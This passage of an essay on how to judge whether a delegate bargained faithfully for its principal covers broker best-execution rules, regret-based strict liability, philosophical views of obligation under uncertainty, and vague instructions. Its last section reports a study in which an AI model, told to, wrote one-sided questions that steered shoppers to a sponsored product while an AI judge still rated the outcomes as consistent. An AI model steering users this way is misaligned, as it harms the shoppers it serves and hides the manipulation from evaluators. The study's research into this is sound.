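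US brokers have a similar duty when they buy or sell securities for customers. *Best Execution and Interpositioning*, a rule from the industry's self-regulator, FINRA, requires "reasonable diligence" to find the best market, so that the price is as favourable as possible "under prevailing market conditions". Factors in judging diligence include how many markets the broker checked and how accessible the quotes were. When price information is scarce, the broker should generally look for other evidence, such as earlier trades or quotes from other firms.

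Brokers still have to examine their results. A firm that doesn't review every order must compare its prices with those of competing markets at least every three months. If the differences are material, it must change where it sends orders or justify not doing so. One poor price doesn't establish a breach, but a firm that ignores a pattern of poor prices has failed to use information it had. FINRA also puts the burden of proof on a broker that trades through certain intermediaries, since the broker knows better than the customer why it did so.

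### The case for judging by results

If the delegate misses a $45 gain, the principal is $45 worse off even if the decision was reasonable. The principal may also be unable to see how hard the delegate tried or what it knew, which makes the ex-ante standard difficult to apply. Strict liability avoids that inquiry by making a party pay for a loss without proof of fault.

Suppose that after each bicycle deal, the delegate must pay its principal the regret, meaning the difference between the outcome and the best possible deal in hindsight. It pays $25 on average if it always offers $50, and $26 if it always offers $60, so the policy that minimizes its payments is also the best one for the principal. The evaluator can calculate the payment from the outcome and the seller's minimum, without the delegate's notes or beliefs. The delegate would need about $25 more in fees to cover the payments. A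 company with thousands of delegates could easily bear the risk, because lucky and unlucky deals would average out.

Strict liability is easy to apply only if the seller's minimum becomes known, and most sellers never reveal it. Strict liability can also discourage useful risks. Suppose the delegate can choose between the usual seller and a second seller whose minimum is known to be $80. The second seller offers a certain gain of $20 and no regret. The usual seller offers an average gain of $25, with an average regret of $25. A delegate that is liable for regret will choose the second seller, which costs its principal $5 on average. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to count the best deal with either seller as the hindsight optimum.

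Even when strict liability works, it determines who pays without showing who was unfaithful. The delegate that always offers $50 owes $25 on average, even though it has no fidelity gap.

### The doctor and the three drugs

Philosophers have a related dispute about whether a person ought to do what would in fact turn out best (the objective view) or what has the best prospects given the evidence (the prospective view).

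Frank Jackson's *Decision-theoretic Consequentialism and the Nearest and Dearest Objection* (1991) gives a case against the objective view. A doctor has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint but not cure it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. Surely she should prescribe drug A, yet she knows that A is not the best drug. On the objective view, she ought to prescribe whichever of B and C is the cure, so by prescribing A she knowingly does wrong.

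A bicycle delegate can be in the same position. If the seller's minimum is between $49 and $51, the best offer is $51 (see section 2). The delegate knows that some lower offer would almost certainly have done better, but it doesn't know which, and trying to save a few cents could lose a gain of about $50.

Michael Zimmerman had defended the objective view, but in *Living with Uncertainty* (2008) he accepts Jackson's case as decisive against it. He argues that A can't be wrong, because a conscientious doctor would prescribe it, and a conscientious person does not deliberately do what she believes to be wrong. For Jackson, the doctor's choice should depend on her own beliefs at the time, while for Zimmerman it should depend on the evidence available to her. If a delegate never opened a message stating the seller's minimum, its offer of $50 may have been right by Jackson's standard but was wrong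 by Zimmerman's.

Defenders of the objective view can reject Zimmerman's premise about conscientious people. Peter Graham's *In Defense of Objectivism about Moral Obligation* (2010) argues that such a person cares more about avoiding serious wrongs than minor ones, so she may prescribe A, a minor wrong, to avoid the risk of killing someone. The objective view also fits the way we ask for advice. If a colleague knew that B was the cure, the doctor would want to hear that she ought to prescribe B, not that A was best given her evidence.

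A principal who learns that the seller would have taken $55 can therefore be right that the delegate "should have" offered $55, but the delegate may still have been faithful. Fidelity concerns what a conscientious delegate would do, and both Zimmerman and Graham expect a conscientious doctor to choose A.

### A principal who needs the bicycle

The ex-ante standard depends on the principal's aims as well as the delegate's information. The $50 offer is best for a principal who cares only about the average gain in dollars. Suppose another principal also has only $100 to spend but needs the bicycle to get to work, and would lose a further $40 without it. Getting the bicycle for p dollars is worth 140 − p to this principal, so the average gain is (140 − p) × p/100, which is highest at an offer of $70.

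| Offer | Average gain, ordinary principal | Average gain, principal who needs the bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | $24 | $40 |
| $50 | $25 | $45 |
| $60 | $24 | $48 |
| $70 | $21 | $49 |
| $80 | $16 | $48 |

A delegate loses $4 on average if it offers this second principal's $100 budget as cautiously as the first one's. In trust law, too, the acceptable level of risk depends on whom the trust serves. According to the comments that the Maine Legislature reproduces, an investment that suits a trust accumulating money for a rich young heir may be too risky for a trust that supports an elderly widow of modest means.

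Often the delegate has only a vague instruction, such as "get me a good deal, I could really use a bike". If the principal's extra need could reasonably be worth anything from nothing to $40, every offer from $50 to $70 is best on some reading, and the evaluator can't call one a failure just by choosing a different reading afterwards. The evaluator can fault an offer of $40, because $50 does better on every reasonable reading, and an offer of $80, because $70 does. The $80 offer falls short by $9 if the extra need is worth nothing and by $1 if it is worth $40, so only $1 of the shortfall is certain.

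Faulting every offer that is not the best on any reading would be too strict. Suppose the delegate knows that the extra need is either zero or $40. An offer of $60 is then not the best in either case, but no other offer beats it in both. It loses only $1 whichever reading is correct, while $50 and $70 each risk losing $4. Like the doctor's drug A, it can be a sensible choice even though the delegate knows that another offer would be better.

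Some aims don't appear in a price. Microsoft Research notes that pressing too hard for a meeting time can damage a valuable relationship. A principal who buys from a neighbour may prefer to pay $10 more to stay on good terms, and an evaluator who counts only dollars would record the $10 as a shortfall.

A delegate can also cause the vagueness in its instructions that later excuses a poor result. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, simulated an assistant that asks one question before a separate program recommends a product. In one example, two shoppers for headphones both answer that comfort matters more to them than battery life, and both receive the same recommendation, which fits their answers equally well. It is right for the shopper who cares most about comfort. The other cares most about a third feature, which the question left out, and the rival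 product would have suited that shopper better (0.76 against 0.53 on Li's scale).

Li then had GPT-6 Sol write the questions. When told to ask about a sponsored product's strength but not its rival's, the model raised the share of sponsored choices from 40% to 70%. A milder instruction, which mentioned the sponsor's interest but asked the model to remain helpful, changed no choices. An AI judge checked 20 recommendations made after one-sided questions and found all of them consistent with the shoppers' answers, although five were clearly worse for the shopper than the alternative.

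Li also calculated the largest loss that a recommendation could cause under any preferences consistent with the answer. This worst-case loss stayed within a small tolerance in 34 of 40 cases after a neutral question, but in only 16 after a one-sided question. An evaluator who saw only the one-sided answer often could not prove that the recommendation was bad. The evaluator should therefore also judge the choice of question, because the resulting doubt does not excuse a delegate that could have asked what its principal wanted and chose not to.
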